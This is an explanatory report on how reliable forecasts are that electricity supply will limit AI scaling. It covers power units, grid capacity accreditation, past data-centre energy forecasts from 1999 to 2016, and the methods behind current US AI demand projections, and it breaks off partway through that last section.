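# How reliable are forecasts that electricity supply will cap AI scaling?

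## What it means for electricity to cap AI scaling

AI scaling is the growth in the computing that developers use to train and run AI models. The electricity this computing uses is rising fast. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that the power required to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year. Many analysts, executives and policy bodies expect electricity supply to fall behind, so that AI growth slows or stops. Such a supply-cap forecast goes further than a demand projection, which only estimates how much electricity computing will use.

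Most of the argument is about the United States, where power supply barely grew for two decades while China's grew enormously. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, starts from the premise that electricity is "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. By contrast, *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, forecasts that power bottlenecks will add months, not years, to construction times.

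### Why AI takes electricity

Developers train a model by running a huge number of calculations over a body of data. Ostrovsky puts a recent frontier training run (one of the most compute-intensive of its time) at around 10^26 calculations. Companies spread these over hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units, or GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI work. Answering a user with the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes about 100 trillion calculations per response. That is a trillion times fewer than the training run, but requests arrive continuously. Nearly all the electricity that enters the chips turns into heat, and removing that heat takes additional electricity.

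Inference probably uses the larger share. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) compares the training of one large model, xAI's Grok 4, with all the electricity that AI used worldwide in 2025, and arrives at about 0.2%. (That understates development as a whole. Ostrovsky notes that companies spend many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and models they never release as on the final run.)

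Training and inference also load a power system differently. In the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that training servers run at 80% of their computing capability on average. They assume only 20% for inference servers by 2030, because companies have to size them for the busiest hours. Training works best with its chips close together, so a country could have plenty of electricity in total but no single site with enough for the largest training run.

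### Power, energy and capacity

Watts measure power, the rate at which something uses electricity, and watt-hours measure energy, the total amount it uses over time. *Measuring electricity*, a primer from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 40-watt light bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours in five hours. Data centres use enough electricity to need larger units, such as the gigawatt (GW), which is a billion watts, and the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a trillion watt-hours. A data centre that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh.

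This conversion is worth doing on any forecast that gives both units. CSIS, drawing on data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, writes that over 80 GW of data centre capacity could come online in the United States by 2030 and consume over 800 TWh per year. But 80 GW running continuously uses only 701 TWh a year. The figures are consistent if the 80 GW covers only the computing equipment, with cooling and losses on top, or if "over 80" means above 90, but CSIS doesn't specify.

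Converting energy back to power is harder because no data centre runs at full capacity all year. Smith and colleagues forecast that all US data centres, not just those used for AI, will consume 649 TWh in 2030. Dividing by 8.76 gives an average draw of 74 GW. They assume that data centres use about half of the grid connection they request, because operators keep spare capacity for backup and maintenance, which gives 148 GW of connections. A headline could use either number and accurately represent the forecast.

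It can also be unclear which equipment a figure in gigawatts covers. Epoch AI calculated that in a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak operation, servers draw 1.53 times as much power as the GPUs inside them. Network switches and other computing equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4. Facility power, meaning everything the site draws, is therefore 2.44 times GPU power, so GPUs account for about 40% of it. The last of the three factors is power usage effectiveness, the ratio of the whole facility's use to that of its computing equipment. It is lower over a full year than at peak, and Smith and colleagues estimate an average of 1.145 for US facilities serving AI in 2024. Facility power at peak is the relevant figure for questions about supply, because supply has to cover all of it.

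ISO New England's *Capacity vs. Energy* defines a power plant's nameplate capacity as the manufacturer's figure for the most it can produce without exceeding its design limits. Grid planners count on less than that when supply is tightest, and the amount they count on is called accredited capacity. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* lists the percentages of nameplate capacity that the largest US grid operator will count: 96% for nuclear, 75% for combined-cycle gas plants, 59% for simple gas turbines without a second fuel, 57% for four-hour batteries and 7% for solar panels that track the sun. On these ratings, meeting 1 GW of steady demand would take about 1.3 GW of combined-cycle gas alone, or about 14 GW of solar alone.

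CSIS reports that US nameplate capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW. But when CSIS applied an earlier set of PJM's ratings to the same plants, it found that accredited capacity had stagnated and may even have fallen, because wind and solar had replaced coal. CSIS calls this a rough adjustment, since each grid operator has its own ratings.

Planners also hold a reserve margin, which is spare capacity above expected peak demand. Missing the target for this margin means slimmer reserves and more risk, but not necessarily that anyone will go without power. PJM missed its reliability requirement for 2028/29, yet its grid still has a reserve margin of 14.7% for that year, according to NRG (2026), an energy company.

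### A ceiling, a delay, or a change of price and place

People who say that electricity will cap AI scaling can mean at least three things, and they often cite evidence for one to support another.

The boldest claim is that total electricity supply will stop AI's growth. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* warns in its headline of a "grinding halt by 2030". Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, extends a projected rise from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030 for another five years and gets 500 GW by 2035, which would take more electricity than all American customers buy today. This is good evidence that tenfold growth every five years can't go on for long, but weak evidence about 2030. Horton's own conclusion is also conditional: companies would need to invest much more in energy now. A predicted ceiling is refuted if AI's power use passes the stated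 level and keeps rising, but a claim that names neither a level nor a date can't be refuted.

A more modest claim is that electricity will delay AI scaling. Enough power will come, but grid connections and power plants will arrive late. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reports that power projects take a median of roughly five years from applying for a grid connection to operating commercially. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* allows one to two years for building an ordinary large data centre. The case for expecting delay rests entirely on the gap between those two figures. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites a warning from the data firm Sightline Climate that as many as half of the world's data centre projects due in 2026 could be late, for reasons that include local opposition as well as power. The delay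 claim would be refuted if sites received power on their planned dates, or if the late ones were waiting for something other than power.

A delay in power supply can easily be mistaken for a cap on growth. Suppose that AI's power use would double every year if nothing stood in the way, and that every project comes a year late. On any given date, the country then has half the capacity it would have had, but capacity still doubles every year. Growth would slow only if the delays kept getting longer. If each year's projects were delayed six months more than the previous year's, capacity would double every 18 months instead of every 12. Distinguishing a delay from a slowdown therefore requires measuring growth over several years rather than capacity on a single date.

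Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, covers an analysis by the insurance broker Howden in which data centre demand grows 19% a year and the grid 2%. The same tenfold ratio appears in TechRadar's headline about a halt. It cannot carry that much weight. Data centres use about 5% of US electricity, according to Our World in Data, so a 19% rise adds about 1% to the national total in a year. A grid growing at 2% can absorb that for now, if other demand holds still. (It won't hold still, and 19% compounds, so there is something to worry about, but the ratio of growth rates is not it.)

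Another version of the claim is that power will cost more or be available only in certain places. Data centres use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, according to Our World in Data, and CSIS reports waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market. Developers have responded by looking elsewhere, including in states that had no data centre capacity. xAI rented mobile gas generators for its Memphis site at a far higher unit cost than grid power. This version would be refuted if prices stayed flat and data centres kept being built in the same places, but neither looks likely.

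Epoch AI estimates that chips cost roughly ten times as much as power in a frontier data centre. If the price of power tripled, their combined cost would rise from 11 units to 13, or about 18%, and a company probably wouldn't cancel a project over that. Getting enough power to one site could be a bigger problem. The largest US power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW, and Ostrovsky thinks that training a frontier model could take 10 GW by the end of the decade. Developers would then have to supply one site from several plants or split the training between sites.

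### When a shortage is the binding constraint

CSIS's phrase "binding constraint" has a definite meaning in economics. An input is the binding constraint when its shortage limits output, so that more of it would raise output and more of any other input would not. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) built a method around this idea for deciding which of a poor country's many problems to fix first.

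Suppose a company has enough chips to draw 1 GW, buildings for 1.2 GW and a power supply of 0.8 GW. Power is the constraint, so another 0.1 GW of electricity would allow more computing, while additional chips would sit unused. Once the company has added 0.2 GW, chips become the constraint and more power alone no longer increases computing. An input can therefore be the constraint and still slow growth very little, if another input would limit growth at a slightly higher level.

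Buyers can also complain about a power shortage that isn't limiting AI scaling. They complain about anything slow or expensive, and Epoch AI points out that companies have an incentive to press for cheaper power whether or not they could manage without it. Power can also be blamed for delays that have other causes. Mills, citing Goldman Sachs, reports that developers cancelled or significantly delayed 86 projects between January and October 2026, and that 76 of them had a direct link to local opposition. More power plants would not have removed that opposition, yet the article's headline quotes a Goldman banker saying that power is "probably the forever bottleneck".

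Idle equipment is better evidence of what limits AI scaling than complaints about shortages are. If power is the limit, finished chips sit in storage waiting for a connection, whereas if chips are the limit, data halls with power stand empty. CSIS wrote in a report from around early 2025 that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity to run the chips they already had. Smith and colleagues, using data gathered up to the end of 2025, describe a chip market "currently constrained by die supply" (a die is the piece of silicon at the heart of a chip). Both could be right about different companies or different times, but electricity and die supply can't each be the one input that limits the whole industry at the same time.

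CSIS and Epoch AI disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. CSIS's case is mainly about delay, since it rests on what it calls speed-to-power, the time a site waits for electricity. CSIS concludes by calling the engineering "not difficult" and puts the burden on policymakers. OpenAI, which stands to gain from faster permits, funded the work. Epoch AI accepts that getting power is hard. They disagree over whether developers who are willing to pay can get round the slow parts of the grid in time.

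### The two test cases

The question becomes concrete if we suppose that US AI data centres will need either 100 GW or 250 GW of facility power by 2030.

The lower level comes from Epoch AI, which expected a need of 30 to 80 GW and then assumed 100 GW as an aggressive case. Later in the same article, Epoch AI gives "around 100 GW" as its best projection. By July 2026, Ostrovsky was describing 100 GW as the level the existing trend leads to. For comparison, all of US industry drew an average of 120 GW in 2025. The higher level comes from a footnote in the Epoch AI article that mentions estimates "in the ballpark of 250 GW". Epoch AI doubts that the US will reach that level but doesn't rule it out.

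Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly also wants 250 GW, but Colvin (2025) describes that as a 2033 goal for data centres worldwide. *Altman's AI Power Grab Is Tone Deaf and Infeasible* (Denning, 2025) compares it to about one-third of peak demand on the US grid, which also shows the scale of the higher test case. Forecasts for all data centres, such as the 183.2 GW by 2030 that S&P Global (2026) reports, include much non-AI computing, so they aren't directly comparable with either test case.

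The conversions above give each case in the other units:

| | Lower case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power at peak | 100 GW | 250 GW |
| Computing equipment alone | 71 GW | 179 GW |
| GPUs alone | 41 GW | 102 GW |
| Electricity per year, if never idle | 876 TWh | 2,190 TWh |
| Combined-cycle gas to match it, nameplate, before any reserve margin | 133 GW | 333 GW |
| Cost of the data centres at $30 billion per GW | $3 trillion | $7.5 trillion |

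Testing a supply-cap forecast against these levels takes several steps. The first is to check how accurate past forecasts of computing's electricity use were. The second is to estimate demand, which depends on whether current projections support 100 GW or 250 GW, how far more efficient chips and software reduce the need, and how many of the data centres that have requested power from utilities will be built. The third is to estimate supply, based on how fast companies can build power plants and how much power developers can get without waiting for the grid. If demand still exceeds supply, a lack of chips, money or local consent may limit scaling before electricity does, and the warnings about power since 2023 offer some evidence on that. The last step is to estimate how many months a power shortage would delay a frontier training run.

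## Checking the record: earlier forecasts of computing's electricity use

### The 1999 forecast

On 31 May 1999, Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. They estimated that the internet already used 290 TWh a year, about 8% of US electricity, and that computers and chips of every kind used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half of the grid would power the digital economy within a decade. The projection was far too high, and mostly for that reason it is probably still the best-known forecast of computing's electricity use.

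*Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints Huber and Mills's article and the argument it started. Huber and Mills assumed that a typical PC and its peripherals drew 1,000 watts and that the average user spent 12 hours a week online. They put this at about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, though it comes to 624. They then added the electricity used by the servers, routers and telephone equipment behind each PC, and the electricity needed to manufacture it all. They accepted that chips were becoming more efficient, but web traffic was doubling every three months, and they expected demand to grow faster than efficiency.

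Mills had set out the estimate in a longer report, *The Internet Begins with Coal*, for the Greening Earth Society. This was an offshoot of the Western Fuels Association, a cooperative that supplies coal to power companies, and Mills was the society's science adviser. He told Amory Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency who had asked for his sources, that the society sponsored one aspect of the research. A forecast that the digital age would run on coal obviously suited a coal group. That was a good reason to check the numbers, but it didn't settle whether they were right. (Mills's main critics had a backer with interests too. The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, which promoted efficient computers through its Energy Star programme, asked for their first review and funded a later one.)

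Those critics worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, or Berkeley Lab. Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, split Mills's total into eight components and corrected each one:

| Component | Mills (TWh a year) | Corrected (TWh a year) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes serving websites | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW each, not 250 kW |
| Smaller web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Five sites to a server, and 0.3 kW each, not 1.5 kW |
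| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Use calculated from minutes of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts for a typical PC, not 1,000 |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 200 watts, and seven hours a week online, not 12 |
| Internet routers | 16 | 4.8 | 0.3 kW each, not 1 kW |
| Local network routers | 8 | 0.4 | 0.05 kW each, not 1 kW |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | 300 kilowatt-hours per PC, a fifth of Mills's figure |
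| Total | 295 | 36 | |

The corrected total is about 1% of US electricity, so Mills was too high by a factor of eight.

The mainframes were the largest item. Mills used an industry count that included any computer costing more than $350,000, but he assumed that each one drew about as much power as Berkeley Lab's new supercomputer, among the most powerful in the world. The IBM machine he cited as an example of current mainframes was rated at a maximum of 6.4 kW. For web servers, he relied on an article that counted 5 million websites and treated most of them as separate machines, although one server can host dozens of sites.

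Koomey and colleagues often used assumptions that favored Mills. They assumed that a PC drew 200 watts, although a recent machine and its monitor drew about 130, and they kept his count of mainframes because they had no better figure. They called their figures preliminary, but the true total was more likely to be below their estimate of 36 TWh than far above it.

Mills stood by his estimate, telling Lovins that a federal survey had found computers in commercial buildings using 4% of the country's electricity in 1995, and that his own model gave a comparable 6% for all computers that year. When he testified to Congress in February 2000, he compared his method to estimating the crowd in a stadium from the hot dogs and soft drinks. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, replied that a ballpark estimate is only as accurate as its assumptions. By then, a fuller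 count by Berkeley Lab had found that all office, telephone and network equipment, including its manufacture, used about 3% of US electricity rather than 13%. If Mills was right about the survey, 3% may be somewhat low, but the survey's 4% is still far below 13%.

National statistics gave an independent check. The head of the EIA told the same hearing that electricity sales had grown by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995, but by only 2.1% a year since, as internet use took off. A new use that had grown to 8% of demand in a few years should have pushed growth up. Koomey's *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die* later listed documents from the dispute, including a 2002 study by the consultancy Arthur D. Little that supported Berkeley Lab's count.

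*My new study of data center electricity use in 2010* (Koomey, 2011) estimated that data centres used between 1.7% and 2.2% of US electricity in 2010. Speakers often compare this 2% with Huber and Mills's forecast of 50%, as NASEO (2026), the association of US state energy officials, did on a slide. The comparison is a little unfair, because Huber and Mills also counted PCs, networks and chip factories. But even if the 3% for all that equipment had doubled by 2010, adding data centres would have brought the total to only about 8%.

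The bad starting point explains much, but not all, of the error. Huber and Mills also predicted that computing's share would almost quadruple in ten years, from 13% to 50%. If they had started from 3% and assumed the same growth, they would have predicted about 12%, which was still too high.

Some good came of the episode. According to Koomey (2008), the first peer-reviewed measurements of data centre electricity use grew out of the controversy.

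### The 2007 report to Congress

Data centres' electricity use rose sharply in the early 2000s, and Congress asked the EPA to study it. In *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency*, Brown, Masanet and colleagues (2007) estimated how many servers, disk drives and network ports were in use, multiplied each count by the annual consumption per device, and added a factor for cooling and power equipment. Their total for 2006 was 61 TWh, or 1.5% of US electricity, more than double the figure for 2000.

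They looked only five years ahead because forecasts of equipment shipments went no further. If efficiency kept improving at its recent pace, they expected consumption to pass 100 TWh by 2011 and peak load to rise from 7 GW to 12 GW, which would require ten more power plants. In another scenario they modelled, operators widely adopted the best existing practices and consumption fell below its 2006 level.

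Consumption barely grew after 2010, and a later Berkeley Lab series implies about 68 TWh in 2011. The main projection was therefore too high by almost half. It would be natural to credit efficiency, which Brown and colleagues had urged on the industry. But Koomey found that the main reason was a smaller stock of servers than they had expected. The recession reduced demand for computing, as Eco-Business' *Data centers’ power use less than was expected* explains, and virtualization, meaning software that lets one server run more programs, reduced the number of machines needed to meet it. (Virtualization is a form of efficiency too, so the distinction isn't perfectly clean.)

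The recession was hard to foresee, but the slowdown had started before it. Koomey (2011), in *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010*, found that growth in the number of servers was already slowing by early 2007, and the report to Congress came out that August. Brown and colleagues had a sound method and reasonable data for 2006, but the boom they expected to continue had begun to fade while they were writing.

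### Forecasts from internet traffic and Bitcoin

Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, looked much further ahead, to 2030, and used a simpler method. They started with an estimate of the electricity that the world's data centres used in 2010. For each later year, they multiplied the previous year's figure by the growth in data traffic and then reduced it for better efficiency:

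electricity this year = electricity last year × (traffic this year ÷ traffic last year) × (1 − efficiency gain)

In Andrae and Edler's middle case, data centres use 196 TWh in 2010 and traffic grows 76-fold by 2030. Efficiency improves by 10% a year until 2021 and 5% a year afterwards, which cuts the electricity needed per unit of traffic by about 80%. Together, these figures give roughly 3,000 TWh in 2030. Across all their cases, data centres use between 3% and 13% of the world's electricity that year. Their highest figure, 51%, is the worst case for all communication technology, including networks, phones, televisions and the manufacture of equipment. Andrae and Edler expected economics to prevent the worst case for data centres.

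The method's first weakness is that electricity use doesn't rise in proportion to traffic. In *Internet Energy Analysis Pitfalls*, Tasoff (2021) reports that Eric Masanet, an energy researcher who worked on the 2007 report, compares a data network to a train. Most of the energy goes into moving the train itself, so doubling the passengers doesn't double the energy used. Ericsson's *Global electricity usage of ICT network operators*, based partly on data from ten operators in thirty countries, likewise found that traffic had grown far faster than the networks' electricity use.

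The result also depends heavily on the efficiency assumption. For the same traffic, raising the annual efficiency gain from 5% to 15% cuts the forecast for 2021 by about 70%. The actual gains seem to have been larger. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) used a detailed count of equipment to re-estimate the world's data centre electricity use from 2010 to 2018 in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*. Computing grew by about 550% over that period, as Hölzle (2020) notes in *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever*, while electricity use rose by only about 6%. Each unit of computing therefore needed 84% less electricity in 2018 than in 2010, an improvement of about 20% a year. Computing isn't the same as traffic, so this doesn't exactly test Andrae and Edler's assumption, but the improvement is well beyond their best case of 15%.

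Their forecast for 2030 can't be checked yet, but if traffic grew evenly, their middle case would have reached about 600 TWh by 2020. *How much energy do data centers use?*, by a co-author of a review of such estimates, puts the credible estimates for that year at 196 to 400 TWh. The forecast's best case, around 280 TWh, falls inside that range. The low end comes from Masanet and colleagues' model. If the true figure is nearer the high end, electricity use in the 2010s was not as flat as their model suggests.

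Forecasts of Bitcoin's electricity use relied on a much shorter record. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete for newly created coins, and their electricity use soared along with Bitcoin's price in late 2017. That December, Newsweek and other outlets extrapolated the recent growth and warned that mining could use all of the world's energy by 2020.

Cryptocurrency mining's electricity use came nowhere near the forecast. Berkeley Lab's next full study, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), cites an EIA estimate of 70 TWh for US mining in 2023. Where data are missing for the period after China banned mining in 2021, it puts the US share of world mining at about 35%. Together these figures suggest that mining used about 200 TWh worldwide, or 1% of the world's electricity use in 2010.

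US mining did grow, using roughly 90 to 250 times as much electricity in 2024 as in 2016, partly because miners left China. But miners buy electricity only while the coins they earn are worth more than the power, so consumption follows the price of Bitcoin. Shehabi and colleagues found that the price accounted for about 86% of the variation in their main estimate for the US. Forecasts that extrapolated the 2017 boom were therefore, in effect, predicting that the price would keep rising rapidly.

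### The forecast that was too low

By the mid-2010s, the researchers who had corrected Mills had good reason to expect little growth. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report, which Koomey quotes at length in *Surprise!*, estimated that US data centres' electricity use had grown by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, 24% from 2005 to 2010, and only 4% from 2010 to 2014. Growth in annual server shipments had fallen from 15% to 3%, and companies were moving work from their own server rooms to very large cloud data centres, which needed fewer machines for the same services. The report's main projection was a 4% rise, from 70 TWh in 2014 to 73 TWh in 2020, and its more efficient scenarios showed consumption falling.

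Growth returned the year after the report came out. Shehabi and colleagues now estimate that US data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, which was 4.4% of US electricity. Average growth was 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2023. (These totals exclude Bitcoin mining.)

The 2016 report overestimated consumption in 2014 and underestimated later growth. These errors partly cancelled out, so its forecast of 73 TWh for 2020 looks close to the 76 TWh estimated for 2018. The report put consumption in 2014 at 70 TWh, but Berkeley Lab (2025) gives a revised figure of 58 TWh. Starting from 58 TWh, the predicted growth of 4% would have brought consumption to about 60 TWh in 2020. The actual figure was probably around 100 TWh, judging by the estimates for 2018 and 2023, which means consumption grew by roughly 70% in six years.

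The base changed for several reasons. Shehabi and colleagues found that more servers had remained in small and in-house data centres, where they did less work and drew less power. They also found that the 2016 report, despite its detailed count of equipment, had made the familiar mistake of extrapolating crudely from an old trend. It assumed that the power draw of the most expensive servers would keep rising by a fixed percentage a year, and so projected machines that drew more power than any that manufacturers had since produced.

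Shehabi and colleagues say that the 2016 scenarios missed the rise of AI, and AI was the largest single cause of their error. Servers with AI chips used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. But ordinary servers' consumption also rose, from about 30 TWh in 2014 to nearly 60 TWh in 2023, which accounts for around two-fifths of the growth in servers' electricity use. The forecast of flat demand would therefore have failed even without AI.

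Part of the earlier saving was also a move that companies could make only once. In 2014, in-house data centres used more than 60% of all server electricity, and by 2023 they used only about 10%. As that shift neared completion, there was less left to gain from it. (Efficiency kept improving in other ways, and how much it can still save is a separate question.)

The change of direction was hard to see at the time. When Masanet and colleagues published their reassuring history of 2010 to 2018, US consumption had already been rising for about three years. Arman Shehabi, a co-author who also led the 2016 and 2024 reports, said in Northwestern's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020) that less detailed analyses had predicted rapid growth without fully considering efficiency. He was right about the past decade, but anyone who relied on his view to forecast the next few years would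 have been badly wrong.

Even estimates for recent years vary and get revised. Smith and colleagues put US consumption in 2024 at 192 TWh and revised the preceding years slightly downwards, mainly because new data showed fewer shipments of AI chips in 2023 and 2024. They report that various organisations' estimates for 2023 range from about 150 to 200 TWh.

### Where the errors came from

| Forecast | Target year | Predicted | Actual | Main causes of error |
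|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Mills (1999) | About 2009 | Half of US electricity for the digital economy | About 2% for data centres alone | Bad base-year data; extrapolated growth |
| Brown and colleagues (2007) | 2011 | Over 100 TWh in the US | About 68 TWh | Extrapolated growth in servers |
| Andrae and Edler (2015) | 2030 | 3–13% of world electricity for data centres | Not yet known; middle case already too high by 2020 | Underestimated efficiency; traffic used as a stand-in for energy |
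| Berkeley Lab (2016) | 2020 | 73 TWh in the US | About 100 TWh | Efficiency and slow server growth assumed to continue; bad base-year data |
| Press reports on Bitcoin (2017) | 2020 | All of the world's energy | About 1% of world electricity, even in 2023 | Extrapolated growth |

Bad base-year data is the easiest fault to catch because it can be checked before the target year arrives. Koomey and colleagues found Mills's errors in only six months, using equipment ratings and a few measurements. A forecast about AI can be checked in a similar way, by comparing its starting figure with independent estimates for the same year. If its figure for all US data centres in 2023 is far outside the range of 150 to 200 TWh, the forecaster needs to explain why.

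Forecasts that extrapolate short-run growth are harder to judge, because rapid growth sometimes continues. It helps to ask what drives the growth and what would have to be true for it to continue. The driver was the price for Bitcoin and a boom in server purchases for the 2007 report. The extrapolation of AI demand to 500 GW by 2035, described earlier, has the same form, although its author used it to argue that something would have to change.

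The two forecasts erred in opposite directions on efficiency. Andrae and Edler allowed for too little improvement, while the 2016 report assumed that efficiency would keep offsetting nearly all the growth in computing. A forecaster who learns only from the first mistake is likely to make the second. In 2020 the record seemed to show that alarming forecasts leave out efficiency, but that lesson was already out of date in the US.

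Masanet and Koomey's 2021 list of common forecasting mistakes, which Tasoff summarises, includes oversimplifying models, treating data traffic as a measure of energy use, forecasting too far ahead, and applying the growth of one part of the industry to the whole. In the 2010s, for example, cloud companies' electricity consumption grew quickly while that of traditional data centres fell. Most of the list's examples are forecasts that were too high, which is understandable because it was written before the scale of the new growth was clear. Masanet admitted that he and Koomey had made the same mistakes in their own work.

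### What the record can test

These cases test demand projections, but they provide little direct evidence about whether electricity supply can keep up, because none of the forecasters predicted a level at which a shortage would stop computing from growing. Huber and Mills instead expected the country to build what the digital economy needed, and said that the future would bring both fibre-optic cables and trains loaded with coal. Their failure shows that people can greatly overestimate how much electricity computing will need, but it doesn't show that the grid could have supplied that much.

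If a power shortage held AI back, data centres would use less electricity than projected, and the projections would look like another case of hype. Anyone scoring today's forecasts would therefore need to know why consumption fell short. In 2011 the reason was a smaller stock of servers than expected, and accounts of that miss point to the recession and better software rather than a lack of power.

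The famous failures are also a selected sample. *How much energy do data centers use?* describes a review by its author and a colleague that found 258 estimates in 46 publications from 2007 to 2021. Only a few of these come up in arguments about AI. People repeat forecasts that were absurd or that support their side, and rarely mention one that was 10% off. The five cases in the table therefore can't show how often forecasts fail, or whether they are usually too high.

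Which forecasts count as failures can also depend on when someone checks them. In *The Cloud Begins with Coal*, Mills (2013) predicted faster growth in the electricity that information technology uses worldwide. Electricity use by US data centres didn't support that forecast for the next few years, and a sceptic could have listed it among the failures, but by 2023 their use had tripled. The increase doesn't show that his reasoning was right, and his forecast covered far more than US data centres.

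Another problem is that the same small group of researchers wrote many of the forecasts and most of the history used to score them. Koomey, Masanet and Shehabi all worked on the 2007 and 2016 reports and co-wrote the 2024 study that supplies the revised figures. In their favour, the revisions made their 2016 forecast look worse.

The record is more useful for judging the likely size of an error. The 2007 and 2016 reports are the best comparison for a serious forecast today, because both used detailed counts of equipment and looked about five years ahead. Consumption came out about a third below the 2007 projection and, measured from the corrected base, about two-thirds above the 2016 one. If a forecast of 100 GW for US AI data centres in 2030 were wrong by the same proportions, the outcomes would be about 68 GW and 165 GW, both below the higher test case of 250 GW. But two forecasts are very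 little evidence, and AI's demand is growing faster than data centres' demand was in either period, so a mistake about the growth rate would compound into a larger error.

A forecast's reliability also depends on how far ahead it looks. Smith (2025), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a presentation by one of that study's authors, explains that forecasts for three to four years ahead can draw on chip orders and on data centres already under construction, while longer ones are much more speculative. A forecast made in late 2026 for 2030 is at the edge of that window, and one for 2035 is well outside it and has to rely much more on assumptions about growth and efficiency.

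## Testing current projections of AI's electricity demand

The leading projections are far apart. *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), from the US research organisation RAND, estimates that AI data centres worldwide could need 327 GW by 2030. The International Energy Agency's 2026 summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects that all the world's data centres, including those not used for AI, will use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of only 108 GW.

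Some of this gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI will grow, but much of it comes from forecasters counting different things. Knowing how each forecaster calculated their number helps separate the two causes.

### Counting chips

Somebody has to buy an AI chip before it can draw power, and only a few companies make them. Smith and colleagues therefore start from shipments. They add each year's new servers to the existing stock, remove AI servers after five years, and multiply what remains by an average power per server:

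average power = (power when working × share of time working) + (idle power × share of time idle)

Multiplying by the hours in a year, and then by power usage effectiveness to cover cooling and losses, gives the electricity used.

The shipment figures are themselves estimates. Smith and colleagues buy them from IDC, a market research firm that estimates revenue from chip sales and converts it to units using modelled prices. IDC's forecast of shipments in 2030 has fallen by as much as half since the 2024 study, while its revenue forecast has risen, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful and more expensive chips. Chip orders are placed only six months to two years ahead, so any figure for 2030 is largely judgement.

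The chips' locations are also hard to determine. IDC has only a worldwide total for the custom chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves. Smith and colleagues have no data to break that total down by location, so they assign all of it to the US, although Google runs some of its chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

The biggest uncertainty is how heavily the chips are used. Berkeley Lab's 2024 study assumed that inference servers ran at 40% of their capability. Industry experts then told the team that the true figure was much lower, but nobody had measurements to confirm it. An idle AI server measured at Brookhaven National Laboratory drew 20% of its rated power, while some in the industry suggested up to 50% for servers that operators keep ready to answer users quickly. When Smith and colleagues raise both idle power and inference utilisation from 20%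 to 30%, their projection of electricity use in 2030 rises from 649 to 782 TWh. Cutting chip shipments by 15% lowers it by only 71 TWh.

### Counting buildings

*US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report by Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), forecasts US data centre capacity building by building and supports the result with a forecast of chip demand. It projects that the US buildout will go from "+21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030".

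The figures, including 84 GW, must be yearly additions rather than running totals, though this isn't obvious. Ontiveros and colleagues also expect the market for on-site power equipment at data centres to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. That is reasonable if the country is adding about 60 GW of data centres a year by then, but makes no sense if it adds only 84 GW over five years. If additions grow at a steady rate between the two dates, they come to about 236 GW from 2026 to 2030, almost three times the total if 84 GW were cumulative.

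Tracking data centre construction by satellite is probably the best way to test projections over the next two or three years, but it is hard to judge which planned projects will be built. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, had 0.3 GW operating in April 2026 and six more US sites under construction, against a projected total of more than 9 GW by 2029. Contracts don't settle which projects will go ahead either. McKinsey's *Powering AI* (2026) calculates that grid connection requests from contracted and high-confidence US projects alone add up to twice the demand McKinsey expects by 2030. Finished buildings can also be partly empty, because operators install servers gradually.

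The method also has too few buildings to work from for 2030. A data centre takes two to three years to get running, according to IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025), so work on many of the sites due then has not begun. For that year, Ontiveros and colleagues have to rely on their forecast of demand for AI.

### Extending a growth rate

A simpler method extrapolates recent growth. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the utility-funded research institute EPRI produced with Epoch AI, starts from 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025 and assigns half of it to the US. The power needs of installed chips had been growing by about 64% a year. Five more years of that growth would bring the US to about 60 GW.

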